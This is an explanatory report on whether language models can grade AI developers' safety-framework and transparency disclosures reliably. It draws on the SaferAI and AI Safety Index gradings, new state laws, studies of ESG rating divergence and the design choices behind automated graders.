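# Can language models reliably grade organizations' safety and governance disclosures?

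## Safety disclosures and the people who grade them

Companies that develop advanced AI publish documents about how they manage its risks. Documents in which an organization describes its own practices are called disclosures. Researchers, campaign groups and regulators read disclosures, and some of them grade what they read with a percentage, a letter or a place in a ranking. Until recently, people did all of that reading. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now score a long policy against a list of criteria and give written reasons for each score, for a few cents a document.

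The reliability of those scores matters more than it did two years ago, because governments have started to require the documents and human graders struggle to keep up. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, read just over a hundred pages of company policy for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and wrote more than 100,000 words to justify their scores. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) needed a year to score 13 companies for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The documents also keep changing. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, replaced its main safety policy in February 2026, just after SaferAI had finished grading the old one.

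### What companies disclose, and what the law asks for

The most studied disclosure is the safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 twelve had delivered, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). (METR is the non-profit that came up with the idea.)

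Most frameworks are sets of if-then rules. The company names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and commits to stronger protections once a model has it. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is the ability to give significant help to people with a basic technical background who want to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The frameworks otherwise differ a good deal. METR found that all twelve describe safeguards for models in use, but only eight set out conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

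Other disclosures are narrower in scope. A system card (or model card) describes a single model's capabilities, limits and safety test results. A transparency report answers a fixed set of questions, which may come from a researcher or a statute. A whistleblowing policy tells employees how and with whom to raise a concern, and what protection they can expect.

California was the first US state to make frameworks compulsory. Its law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and obliges a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on its website. Because the law requires compliance, a company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what legally counts as a violation. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer,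 the state trusts companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence because they hold most of the expertise, while public bodies check the claims. California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed a framework must be.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It closely follows California's law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a transparency report and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a framework. The state's public records law does not cover the incident reports, so outside graders will not see them, according to Bot Mutiny's *New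 York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

New York opened its registration portal on November 10, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027. Both laws could still face federal challenges. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

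The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and a developer can show that it meets these duties by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories give their framework to a regulator, the EU's AI Office, whereas the American laws require publication. The Code is also more specific than those laws about what a framework should contain. It asks for measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

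A company that has to satisfy several regulators may have more than one framework, and a grader then has to choose which one to grade. Anthropic issued a separate compliance framework in December 2025, but SaferAI graded Anthropic's older policy because it was more comprehensive.

### Three gradings by people

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) was the first serious proposal for grading these documents. Only four companies had published a framework at the time. A rubric is a list of criteria with instructions for scoring each. This one has seven criteria, broken down into 21 more concrete indicators. Two criteria concern whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, three concern whether the company is likely to follow it, and two concern whether outsiders can check. Graders give each criterion a grade from A to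 F. They could work by survey, by audit with access to confidential material, or by the Delphi method, in which experts grade separately, discuss their reasons in a workshop and then may revise their grades.

Alaga and colleagues did not grade any real companies, and they expected consistent grading to be difficult. They wrote that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively and that graders might find the six grades hard to tell apart. For example, a framework earns a D if the effort behind it is "not commensurate with the stakes" and an E if it is "clearly not commensurate".

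In its study, SaferAI tried to fix this by grading in much finer detail. It scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, for 780 scores in all, and took its standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governing the process. One criterion is whether the company states, at least in words, the maximum risk it will accept in each area. Each score is one of seven values from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment), and firm promises score higher than vague ones.

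The scores were low. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing answer on every criterion would score 54%, so even by the industry's own standards there was plenty of room to improve. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%; SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. These scores are for the 2025 frameworks, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy rather than the current version 3. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

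SaferAI says its grading involves a lot of judgment. The line between a criterion that a company has "partially addressed" (25%) and one it has "moderately addressed" (50%) is not always sharp, and "reasonable evaluators might disagree" about whether a passage satisfies a given item. One researcher scored three of the four groups and a second scored the fourth. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team discussed the scores until little disagreement remained. SaferAI published the quotation and reasoning behind every score, so anyone can dispute a particular one.

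Because the reviewers saw scores that colleagues had already given, this procedure doesn't measure how much two people would have differed if they had graded independently. Such differences could change close rankings. A criterion of average weight makes up 1/65 of the total, so moving it from 25% to 50% raises the overall score by about 0.4 points. Three such changes in OpenAI's favor would put it ahead of Anthropic, but no plausible number would put Cohere first.

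The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six domains, only one of which is safety frameworks, using 37 indicators. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Institute staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, from public sources and from a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, with no set weights for the indicators. The institute converted the letters to numbers (an A is 4.0, an F is 0), averaged the experts' grades within each domain, and then averaged the domains. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

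Letting experts choose the weights is useful because a good reviewer may notice that one glaring failure outweighs five tidy policies. It also means that two experts can agree on every fact and still give different grades. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges this tension but keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot compute how much the panel disagreed. An average of C could come from two experts who both gave a C, or from one who gave a B and one who gave a D. This is a serious gap for anyone testing whether a language model grades as well as an expert, because the natural benchmark is how closely experts agree with each other.

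The Transparency Index is the only one of the three gradings that publishes such a yardstick. Wan and colleagues asked 100 yes-or-no questions about each of 13 companies, and a company's score is the number of points it earned. The questions cover what a company discloses, not how good its practices are. For example, they cover whether a company discloses a policy to protect whistleblowers, whereas the Safety Index also rates the policy's quality and the company's record. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, each scored 14. The average was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier, but the team had made many of the questions stricter since then.

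Two team members independently scored each of the 1,300 answers and agreed on 89.4% of them. They settled the other 138 by discussion. The companies could then respond, and their clarifications and new disclosures raised the average score by almost ten points and AI21 Labs' score by 19. So a good part of a company's score reflects its willingness to engage with the index.

Seven companies submitted their own reports for the index. For the other six, the team searched public sources, using both people and an AI agent built on Claude. On average, the agent missed information that people had found for 8 indicators per company, and found information that people had missed for 13. It also returned material that only looked relevant, which took expertise to weed out, and people still did the scoring.

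### Measuring agreement

Reliability is how closely repeated or parallel gradings of the same disclosure agree. Validity is how well a grade measures what it is meant to measure. A grader that awarded one point per page would be reliable, but its grades would not be a valid measure of safety. A panel of experts may ask the right question but answer it differently each time, which makes its grades unreliable.

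SaferAI acknowledges that its study has limited validity because it checks only whether a commitment is present. A company can therefore score well for defining a danger threshold even if it sets the threshold too high to catch anything. Reading the document also cannot establish whether the company does what it wrote.

Reliability is easier to put into numbers. Rank correlation runs from -1 to 1 and tells how similarly two raters order the same items; 1 means the same order and -1 the exact reverse. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both graded the frameworks of five companies:

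| Company | Stelling and colleagues, overall score | Rank | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks grade | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 1 | B- | 1 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2 | C+ | 2 |
| Meta | 21% | 3 | C- | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4 | C | 3 |
| xAI | 16% | 5 | D | 5 |

The usual formula, Spearman's, squares the difference d between each company's two ranks and adds up the squares. With n companies, the correlation is 1 - 6Σd²/(n(n² - 1)). Only Meta's and Google DeepMind's ranks differ, by one place each, so the sum is 2 and the correlation is 1 - 12/120, or 0.9.

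That strong agreement should be treated with caution because it covers only five companies. The two gradings are also not independent, since the institute's panel used SaferAI's indicators and evidence in this domain, and several companies revised their frameworks between the gradings. Rank correlation also doesn't measure how harsh a rater is. If one grader gives three companies 80, 70 and 60, and another gives them 30, 20 and 10, their rank correlation is a perfect 1. Agencies' ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records provide far more evidence on how raters diverge.

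Weighted kappa is a stricter measure of agreement between two raters who grade on an ordered scale. It penalizes large gaps between their grades more than small ones and corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average gap between the raters' grades to the average gap expected if those grades were paired at random. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

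Suppose one grader gives four frameworks an A, B, C and D. A second gives them A, B, D and C, and a third gives them D, B, C and A. The second and third graders each match the first on two frameworks, so their percentage agreement with the first is the same. But the second grader swaps the two lowest grades, for an average gap of 0.5 grades, while the third swaps the highest and lowest, for an average gap of 1.5. Random pairing would give an average gap of 1.25. Weighted kappa, which compares each grader's gap with the random one, is therefore 0.6 for the second grader and -0.2 for the third.

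Correcting for chance agreement makes a difference to real figures too. On yes-or-no questions all disagreements count equally, so kappa is simply the rate of agreement corrected for chance. In the first round of the Transparency Index, companies earned about 31 points out of 100. Two scorers who each said yes at random 31% of the time would agree on about 57% of the answers. The team's scorers agreed on 89.4%, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.75. This is good agreement, but the scorers were trained and the questions were narrow, asking only whether a company had disclosed a particular fact. Experts have far more room to differ on whether a safety framework is credible, so a language model that fell short of 0.75 on that question might still be doing as well as a second expert would.

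## Why ESG rating agencies disagree about the same company

Investors have bought ESG ratings since the 1980s. Several agencies now rate the same thousands of companies every year, and they often disagree. Their ratings are the best available record of how consistently professional graders with large staffs assess the same companies.

In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six ESG rating agencies: KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. Their main sample was the 924 companies that all six rated in 2014. They measured agreement with the Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves instead of their order. The correlation between two agencies averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with the highest between Sustainalytics and Moody's ESG. Average agreement was highest on the environment (0.53), lower on social matters (0.42)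 and lowest on governance (0.30).

Credit ratings, by comparison, correlate at 0.99. Credit agencies all try to predict one event, a default, and they work from accounts that follow mature standards. ESG agencies have no such event to predict, and companies have a lot of freedom over what they report. An investor can struggle to tell a leader from an average performer, since some companies in Sustainalytics' top 10% score below average at other agencies.

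### Scope, measurement and weight

Two agencies can rate the same company differently for three reasons. They may differ in scope, as when one counts lobbying and the other ignores it. They may differ in measurement, as when one judges labor practices by staff turnover and the other by lawsuits. Or they may agree on every score but weight the scores differently.

Separating these is hard because the agencies use different sets of indicators. Refinitiv used 282 and Moody's ESG used 38. Berg and colleagues collected all 709 indicators from the six agencies and sorted them by the attribute each one is meant to measure. They created a category whenever at least two agencies had an indicator for the same attribute, which gave them 64 categories. The water category holds eleven indicators, including one from Refinitiv on water recycling and one from MSCI on how companies manage water stress. Around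 90 indicators had no counterpart at any other agency, so each became its own category. Only ten categories appear in all six ratings, and three of the agencies had no indicator for taxes.

An agency's score in a category is the average of its indicators in that category. The researchers did not know the agencies' exact formulas for combining scores, so they used regression to estimate the non-negative weights that best reproduced each agency's ratings. The estimated weights explain 79% of the variation in MSCI's ratings and at least 90% for each of the other agencies.

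The split itself is simple arithmetic. Let s be an agency's score for a company in a category, and w the weight that the agency puts on that category. The gap between A's and B's ratings of the company is the sum of three parts:

- Scope = Σ w_A s_A (categories only A covers) − Σ w_B s_B (categories only B covers)
- Measurement = Σ w* (s_A − s_B) (categories both cover)
- Weight = Σ [(w_A − w*) s_A − (w_B − w*) s_B] (categories both cover)

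Here w* is the single set of weights that comes closest to reproducing both agencies' ratings on the categories they share. The measurement component is the gap that would remain on those categories if both agencies used w*. The weight component is the rest of the gap on those categories.

Berg and colleagues' 2020 draft of *Aggregate Confusion* examines ratings of the mining company Barrick Gold. Refinitiv rated Barrick half a standard deviation above average, while KLD rated it 1.1 standard deviations below. When the ratings are calculated with the estimated weights, the gap between them is 1.60, of which 0.41 comes from differences in scope, 0.77 from measurement and 0.42 from weight. The agencies' different scores for remuneration account for about a third of the whole gap.

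### A worked example

Suppose raters A and B grade the same AI company out of 100. The company, raters and numbers are all invented.

| Criterion | A's score | A's weight | B's score | B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger thresholds | 80 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.3 |
| Security | 60 | 0.3 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Whistleblower protection | 90 | 0.2 | not covered | – |
| Incident reporting | not covered | – | 40 | 0.2 |
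| **Overall grade** | **76** | | **43** | |

The gap is 33 points. Berg and colleagues estimate the compromise weights from hundreds of companies. With only one company, the midpoint between the raters' weights is enough, which gives 0.4 each for danger thresholds and security.

Scope contributes 10 points because A gets 18 points (0.2 × 90) from whistleblower protection, which B ignores, while B gets 8 points (0.2 × 40) from incident reporting, which A ignores.

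Measurement contributes 20 points: 0.4 × (80 − 50) = 12 for danger thresholds and 0.4 × (60 − 40) = 8 for security.

Different weights account for the last 3 points of the gap. Compared with the compromise weights, A puts 0.1 more on danger thresholds and 0.1 less on security. Its score is higher on danger thresholds, so this adds 8 − 6 = 2 points to its grade. B does the reverse, which changes its grade by −5 + 4 = −1 point and makes the difference 2 − (−1) = 3 points.

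So measurement makes up 61% of this gap, scope 30% and weight 9%. If B adopted A's weights for the two shared criteria, its grade would rise only from 43 to 45. The raters would learn much more by discussing why one of them gave the danger thresholds an 80 and the other a 50.

### What drives the real disagreements

Berg and colleagues split the gap between agencies' ratings into measurement, scope and weight for all 924 companies and all fifteen pairs of agencies. They measured divergence as the variance of the gap across companies. On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

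The sources of disagreement vary widely between pairs of agencies. Scope accounts for 81% of the disagreement between KLD and MSCI, probably because MSCI had bought KLD and the two ratings drew on similar data. Measurement accounts for 79% of the disagreement between Moody's ESG and Refinitiv. MSCI differs from every other agency mainly in scope, because it is the only one that also scores how relevant each issue is to each company.

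Differences in weights explain only a small share of the disagreement, even though the agencies have different priorities. KLD gives the most weight to climate risk management, product safety and remuneration, while Moody's ESG gives the most to diversity, environmental policy and labor practices. These differences have little effect when a company's scores are similar across categories. If an agency scores a company high on nearly everything, the total will be high under almost any weights.

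Agencies measure the same thing differently even when the facts are public. It should be easy to establish whether a company's chief executive also chairs the board, yet the agencies' scores on this correlate at only 0.59. Their scores on membership of the UN Global Compact, a corporate responsibility pact, correlate at 0.92. The average correlation on water is 0.36. On lobbying, the scores from Sustainalytics and Moody's ESG are negatively correlated, so companies that do well with one tend to do badly with the other. The agencies agree more on the environment as a whole than on water or energy alone, which suggests that some differences cancel out when they add up their scores.

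The exact percentages vary between analyses, and the order of measurement and scope depends somewhat on the method, but weight always contributes least. Berg and colleagues repeated the analysis with data from 2017 and found much the same. When they used 26 broader categories from an outside standard-setter, the share for measurement rose to 60%. When they used a different method, which measures how much each source helps to predict one agency's rating from another's, scope mattered as much as measurement. An article from MIT Sloan, apparently based on an early draft, gives 50% for measurement, 37% for scope and 13% for weight.

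*Peer Groups Matter* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) argues that the three-way split omits differences in how agencies define industries. Most ESG agencies grade companies relative to others in their industry, so the same company can look good in one agency's peer group and mediocre in another's. Refinitiv classifies British American Tobacco under food and beverages, while MSCI and S&P classify it under tobacco. In 2014, S&P's tobacco group had nine companies and MSCI's had 36.

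To isolate the effect of peer groups, Kim and colleagues took metrics for which Refinitiv and S&P both supply raw figures and simulated the ratings that each agency's method would produce. Peer groups explained about 30% of the difference between the agencies' industry-level scores when the raw figures nearly matched. When the raw figures differed a lot, peer groups still mattered about half as much as measurement did. The effect is smaller for individual companies, since differences in how agencies treat whole industries explain under 5% of the variation in overall ratings. Berg and colleagues' method doesn't separate peer groups from other factors, so it probably counts much of their effect as measurement.

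The finding is a good reason to grade against fixed standards, as SaferAI did when it scored AI companies' safety frameworks. A grader who scores companies relative to each other has to choose the comparison group, and that choice can change a company's grade even when its document stays the same.

### The rater effect

An analyst who thinks well of a company may score it generously on everything, which psychologists call the halo effect. Berg and colleagues looked for this in the category scores, using the broader term "rater effect".

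High scores across the board don't prove anything by themselves, because a well-run company may deserve them. The telltale pattern is one agency scoring a company high in most categories while another agency scores it low in most of the same categories. To test for this, the researchers tried to predict category scores from different pieces of information and recorded how much of the variation each combination explained:

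| Information used to predict a score | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| The company | 22% |
| The company, and how each agency treats it overall | 38% |
| The company, and how it does in each category | 47% |
| All of the above | 62% |

Accounting for how each agency treats a company overall raises the explained share of the variation in scores from 22% to 38% in one comparison and from 47% to 62% in the other. The second comparison is more convincing because it already allows for a company being, say, good on water and bad on safety. So about 15% of the variation in scores depends on which agency is rating the company, whatever the category.

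A second test measured how few categories can reproduce an agency's overall rating. For S&P Global, a tenth of the categories explain 75% of the variation in its ratings, which suggests that many of its category scores move together and add little information of their own. For MSCI, a tenth of the categories explain only 13%, so this overlap is much greater at some agencies than at others.

Neither test can establish the cause. Agencies tend to assign analysts to companies rather than to topics, so one analyst's overall opinion of a company could influence all its scores. S&P Global told Berg and colleagues about another possible cause, which is that some agencies can't give a good score on an indicator if the company left the matching question in a questionnaire blank. A company that skips many questions then gets many low scores, whatever the analysts think of it. Agencies could also have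 financial reasons to favor certain companies, though the researchers have no evidence of that.

These causes call for different remedies. An agency can have each analyst score one topic for every company if opinions are the problem, but this won't help if the problem is blank answers. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index could have this second problem, because only five of its nine companies answered the survey.

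### Whether more disclosure helps

In *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019) predicted that ESG rating agencies would disagree more about companies that disclose more. Researchers have found the opposite for credit ratings and analysts' earnings forecasts, which agree more when companies disclose more.

One proposed explanation is that agencies agree more when a company discloses less. If a company publishes nothing about workplace injuries, agencies fall back on similar rules of thumb, such as assuming the worst or the industry average. Once it publishes an injury rate, each agency has to decide whether that rate is good. If it also publishes deaths and lost workdays, each has to decide which figure matters most.

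The study covered 5,637 companies in 69 countries from 2004 to 2016, with ratings from MSCI, Thomson Reuters and Sustainalytics on a scale of 0 to 100. It measured disagreement as the standard deviation of a company's ratings in a given year, which averaged 12.3 points. It measured disclosure with a Bloomberg score that reflects how many ESG data points a company publishes.

Rating agencies disagreed more about a company when it disclosed more. In an analysis that compared each company with itself over time, a one-standard-deviation increase in disclosure was associated with 1.4 more points of disagreement, or about 11% of the average. For example, the software company Workday adopted new reporting guidelines in 2015, and its sustainability report grew from 54 pages to 98. Thomson Reuters then raised its environmental rating, MSCI lowered it, and Sustainalytics left it unchanged.

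Companies choose how much to disclose, so some other change in a company could be causing both its disclosure and the disagreement about its rating. Christensen and colleagues therefore looked at countries and stock exchanges that made ESG disclosure compulsory at different times. The affected companies disclosed more, and disagreement about them grew relative to disagreement about companies elsewhere. This is better evidence that disclosure increases disagreement, but it depends heavily on a few countries, and the researchers advise caution.

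In a later summary for investors, Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi report that agencies disagree more about outcomes, such as the share of employees who are women, than about inputs, such as whether a company has a diversity policy. Disclosure also widened the disagreement most for outcomes. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use ratings to hold companies to account, because people usually care about outcomes. Agencies could make their ratings agree more by checking only for policies, but investors would then learn less from them.

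Studies differ on whether disclosure increases disagreement. *Does Voluntary ESG Reporting Resolve Disagreement among ESG Rating Agencies?* (Kimbrough, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines American companies, which could choose whether to publish an ESG report. Agencies disagreed less about the companies that did. The team's post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Can Corporate ESG Reports Clear Up ESG Ratings Confusion?* (2022), adds that longer reports were associated with less disagreement, but reports with a more positive tone were associated with more. The reduction in disagreement was larger when an outside firm, especially an accounting firm, had vouched for the report.

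The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Christensen and colleagues counted data points for companies around the world, while Kimbrough and colleagues mainly compared American companies that published a report with those that did not. Companies that choose to publish a report may also be easier to rate for other reasons. *ESG Rating Disagreement and ESG Disclosure*, a later review by the same team (Kimbrough, Wang and colleagues), covers 51 papers and concludes that disclosure can reduce disagreement, depending on the kind of disclosure and the institutions around it.

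This means the new laws in California and New York may produce many more documents from AI companies without making graders agree more. Every grader can give a zero to a company that publishes nothing about whistleblowing, but if it publishes ten pages, they have to judge whether the policy is any good, and they can disagree about that. A common format and outside checks seem more likely to help than a larger volume of disclosures.

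### Disagreement that should stay

Some of this divergence reflects investors' different priorities rather than error. An investor who cares mostly about child labor needs different ratings from one who cares mostly about carbon emissions, so agencies that serve them should differ in scope and weight. Berg and colleagues call such differences legitimate and even desirable. They object only to measurement divergence, because they think ratings should ultimately rest on facts that anyone can check.

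In a later piece also titled *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) expects the divergence to persist because ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome, whereas credit ratings have defaults. Berg favors standard rules for what companies disclose but warns that regulating how agencies interpret those disclosures may hinder innovation.

Some disagreement over measurement is legitimate. In Berg and colleagues' scheme, an agency that judges labor practices by turnover and one that judges them by lawsuits differ in measurement, but neither has made a mistake. They disagree about what good labor practices are, which is a disagreement about values at a more detailed level. The 56% attributed to measurement therefore includes both differences of opinion and errors, and the study can't separate the two. The 0.59 correlation on whether one person is both chief executive and board chair looks much more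 like error.

Berg and colleagues argue in their draft that once a reader has decided what matters, two graders working for that reader have no legitimate reason to differ in scope (which issues they grade) or weight (how much each issue counts).

### Applying the split to AI companies and model graders

Anthropic ranks first in the AI Safety Index but in the middle of the Transparency Index. Most of this gap is probably because the Safety Index grades practices while the Transparency Index grades disclosure. A secretive company with careful engineers could do well on the Safety Index but would do badly on the Transparency Index. Both indexes, however, put xAI at or near the bottom.

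Whether this counts as scope or measurement depends on how broad the categories are. For instance, both indexes cover whistleblowing. Checking that a policy is public and judging its quality are two measurements of the same thing if "whistleblowing" is one category, but they differ in scope if "publishes a policy" and "has a good policy" are separate categories. Berg and colleagues faced the same choice. If they had matched only identical indicators, they would have found no overlap between the agencies and attributed all of the divergence to scope.

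Berg and colleagues calculated percentages for ESG ratings, but no one could do the same for these two indexes, because the Safety Index has no set weights and a regression can't recover weights for 37 indicators from the grades of nine companies. The split is still useful as a checklist, since a reader should decide which question they want answered before judging which index is right about Anthropic.

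Whoever writes the rubric for model graders can prevent differences in scope and weight by giving every model the same criteria and weights, as long as the models follow their instructions. The models can still differ in measurement, which was the largest source of disagreement among the ESG agencies. In their draft, Berg and colleagues recalculated the agencies' ratings using only shared categories and common weights. The average correlation rose only from 0.54 to 0.63, after a correction for the narrower spread of the new ratings.

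The same thing happens in the invented example. If A and B both drop the criteria they don't share and weigh the other two equally, A's grade is 70 and B's is 45. The gap falls from 33 points to 25, which is still more than the 20 points measurement originally contributed, because the two remaining criteria now make up the entire grade.

Language models that grade the same document with the same detailed rubric should agree more than ESG rating agencies do, because the agencies often use different indicators and collect their own data. The models can still differ in interpretation, such as whether a passage "partially" or "moderately" addresses a criterion. If each model searches the web for its own evidence, their grades can also differ because they found different evidence.

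Averaging several graders' scores can reduce the effect of any one grader's errors, but it helps less when the graders tend to make the same errors. Berg and colleagues also caution investors about averaging indicators from different agencies, because the rater effect means the discrepancies are not random. A grader that favors one company will tend to raise that company's average on every criterion.

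## How a language model turns documents into a grade

A model grader is a language model together with its prompt and any search tools. Whoever builds one decides which documents to include, which passages to supply for each criterion, what to ask in the prompt, what form the answers should take and how to combine them into a grade. Two graders built on the same model can therefore give very different grades.

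*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) describes a grader that automates the whole process of scoring how fully developers document their AI models. The rubric has eight weighted sections, from basic model details (15%) to safety evaluation (25%). The paper's text mentions 23 subsections, but its table of weights lists 36. For each subsection, such as "Jailbreak" (tests of whether users can trick the model into breaking its rules), software writes search queries and collects passages from the web. Three language models read the passages and separately label the documentation "Detailed", "Mentioned" or "Absent". The grader takes the majority label for each subsection and uses fixed weights to turn the labels into a score out of 100.

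Grading 50 models this way cost less than $3, or under six cents per model for 108 judgments (three votes on each of 36 subsections). However, Mamirov and colleagues report neither a comparison with human scores nor how often the three grading models agreed. They ran the grader on many kinds of models, which shows that it can process varied documents but not that its grades are right.

### Finding the documents

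The safest choice is to grade a fixed set of documents, as SaferAI did when it graded one framework per company. Readers then know what the grade covers, but the grader misses anything the company published elsewhere. A grader can also start from one document and follow its links, or search the open web as the Atlas does. These methods find more documents, but some are irrelevant or about the wrong model.

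Xu, Wang and Tan (2026), in *ES-Trace*, measured how much this choice matters. They graded 26 models that write computer code on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, such as data licensing, workers' pay and carbon emissions. Each aspect gets a score from 0 to 5 for how specific and checkable the disclosure is. They first graded only the model cards, then added linked documents in stages:

| Documents graded | Mean score out of 5 |
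|---|---|
| Model card only | 1.77 |
| Plus the publisher's documents listed in the card's data fields | 2.58 |
| Plus the publisher's documents linked in the card's text | 2.71 |
| Plus linked documents by other organizations | 2.82 |

A model's score on each aspect is the highest that any of its documents earns, so adding documents could not lower the mean. The gains were large and uneven. The card for OLMo 2, for example, has nothing on emissions, but the technical paper gives a figure of about 154 tonnes, so the model's emissions score rises from 0 to 5 once the grader reads the paper. Kimi K2.7 Code gained nothing on any aspect. IBM's Granite models rose from sixth place among ten model families to first, and the last part of that rise came from other organizations' documents about the data IBM used.

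The choice of documents also changed the apparent trend. Between successive releases, the model cards alone showed 14 large drops in disclosure and 7 large gains, while the full set of linked documents showed 7 large drops and 16 large gains.

Adding documents also brought the ranking closer to that of human graders. For the six developers that appear in the 2024 Transparency Index, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores rose from 0.26 with model cards alone to 0.66 with all the documents. Six developers is a small sample, and the index mostly covered different models and used information that companies had submitted.

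Using more documents also makes it more likely that a model gets credit for another model's disclosures. StarCoder2-15B got a 5 for emissions because its card links to a paper that reports emissions, but only for two smaller versions. Two of the Qwen cards link to repositories that now describe newer models. Correcting such mistakes lowered the overall means by at most 0.03 points, so they hardly affect a survey of the industry, but they matter a lot more to someone who wants to know about one company.

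The Transparency Index team tested whether an AI agent could do the searching. The agent and the people each found information that the other had missed. Wan and colleagues report that the agent found more than the people did for five of the six companies and tied for the sixth, Alibaba, but its advantage depended on the topic. Information about how companies distribute and monitor their models is scattered over many web pages, and the agent found extra material on 3 to 14 of these indicators per company. Information about training data and computing power is usually deep inside a few technical documents. On those topics, the agent found extra material on at most one indicator and missed material on up to eight.

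People still reviewed every item the agent found to remove the irrelevant ones. People's own main mistake was overlooking things. The trial used Claude 4 in mid-2025, so newer agents may do better. The Atlas has no such human review, so a passage that merely looks relevant can earn points.

### Choosing the passages

The next decision is whether the model reads whole documents or selected passages. Passages take less computing power to process and limit the input to text relevant to the criterion, but the model can't give credit for anything the selection leaves out. Selecting passages by heading doesn't work well. In 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use the model.

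Xu and colleagues mixed the two approaches. Their grader reads most documents whole, but from technical papers it gets only the tables and any paragraph that contains certain keywords, along with that paragraph's heading and the paragraph after it. A paper that discusses pay in unexpected words will score too low, so they treat scores for papers as minimums. Their longest prompt filled about a tenth of what the model could read at once, so the excerpts could have been much longer.

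Grading from selected passages is riskier for safety frameworks, because a framework may make a promise in one section and allow exceptions in another. A grader given only the promise will score the framework too high. Frameworks are also short enough for a model to read in full for every criterion. Selected passages make more sense for long system cards and web searches.

### Writing the prompt

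A prompt can contain the whole rubric or a single criterion, and it can use the rubric as written or a version that a model has rewritten. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested five methods for RAND, an American research organization:

- Single rubric: one prompt contains the text and the whole rubric, and the model returns a score.
- Metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric with more detailed rules and examples.
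- List of items: the model checks each required item in a separate prompt, and software counts how many are present.
- Criteria decomposition: a model splits the rubric into smaller criteria, and an algorithm chooses their weights.
- Prompt optimization: software tries out different wordings and keeps the one with the smallest error on practice examples that a model has written.

The test material was 235 school essays, 48 answers to biology questions, 596 responses to harmful requests, and 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA. Experts had scored all of it. Dev and colleagues measured how far each grader's scores were from the experts' on average, as a share of the scale, so an error of 10% means 10 points on a scale of 100. These are the errors for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (a dash means that they did not test the method on that material):

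| Method | Essays | Biology answers | Harmful requests | Agent logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4% | 12.0% | 9.8% | 3.8% |
| Metaprompting | 13.1% | 12.9% | 43.6% | 13.3% |
| List of items | – | 14.4% | – | 8.6% |
| Criteria decomposition | 13.6% | – | 23.5% | – |
| Prompt optimization | 20.2% | 12.2% | 46.9% | 18.8% |

The single rubric, the simplest method, had the smallest error on everything except the essays, where metaprompting did better by a margin that could easily be due to chance. Dev and colleagues suspect that the rewritten rubrics added noise and that prompt optimization fitted the prompt too closely to its practice examples.

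Smaller models sometimes did better when they graded one item at a time. On the biology answers, grading this way cut the error of Claude 3.5 Haiku from 26.3% to 15.5% and that of GPT-4o mini from 17.5% to 14.8%. A small model may be less accurate when it applies many criteria at once, though with only 48 answers, some of the improvement could be luck.

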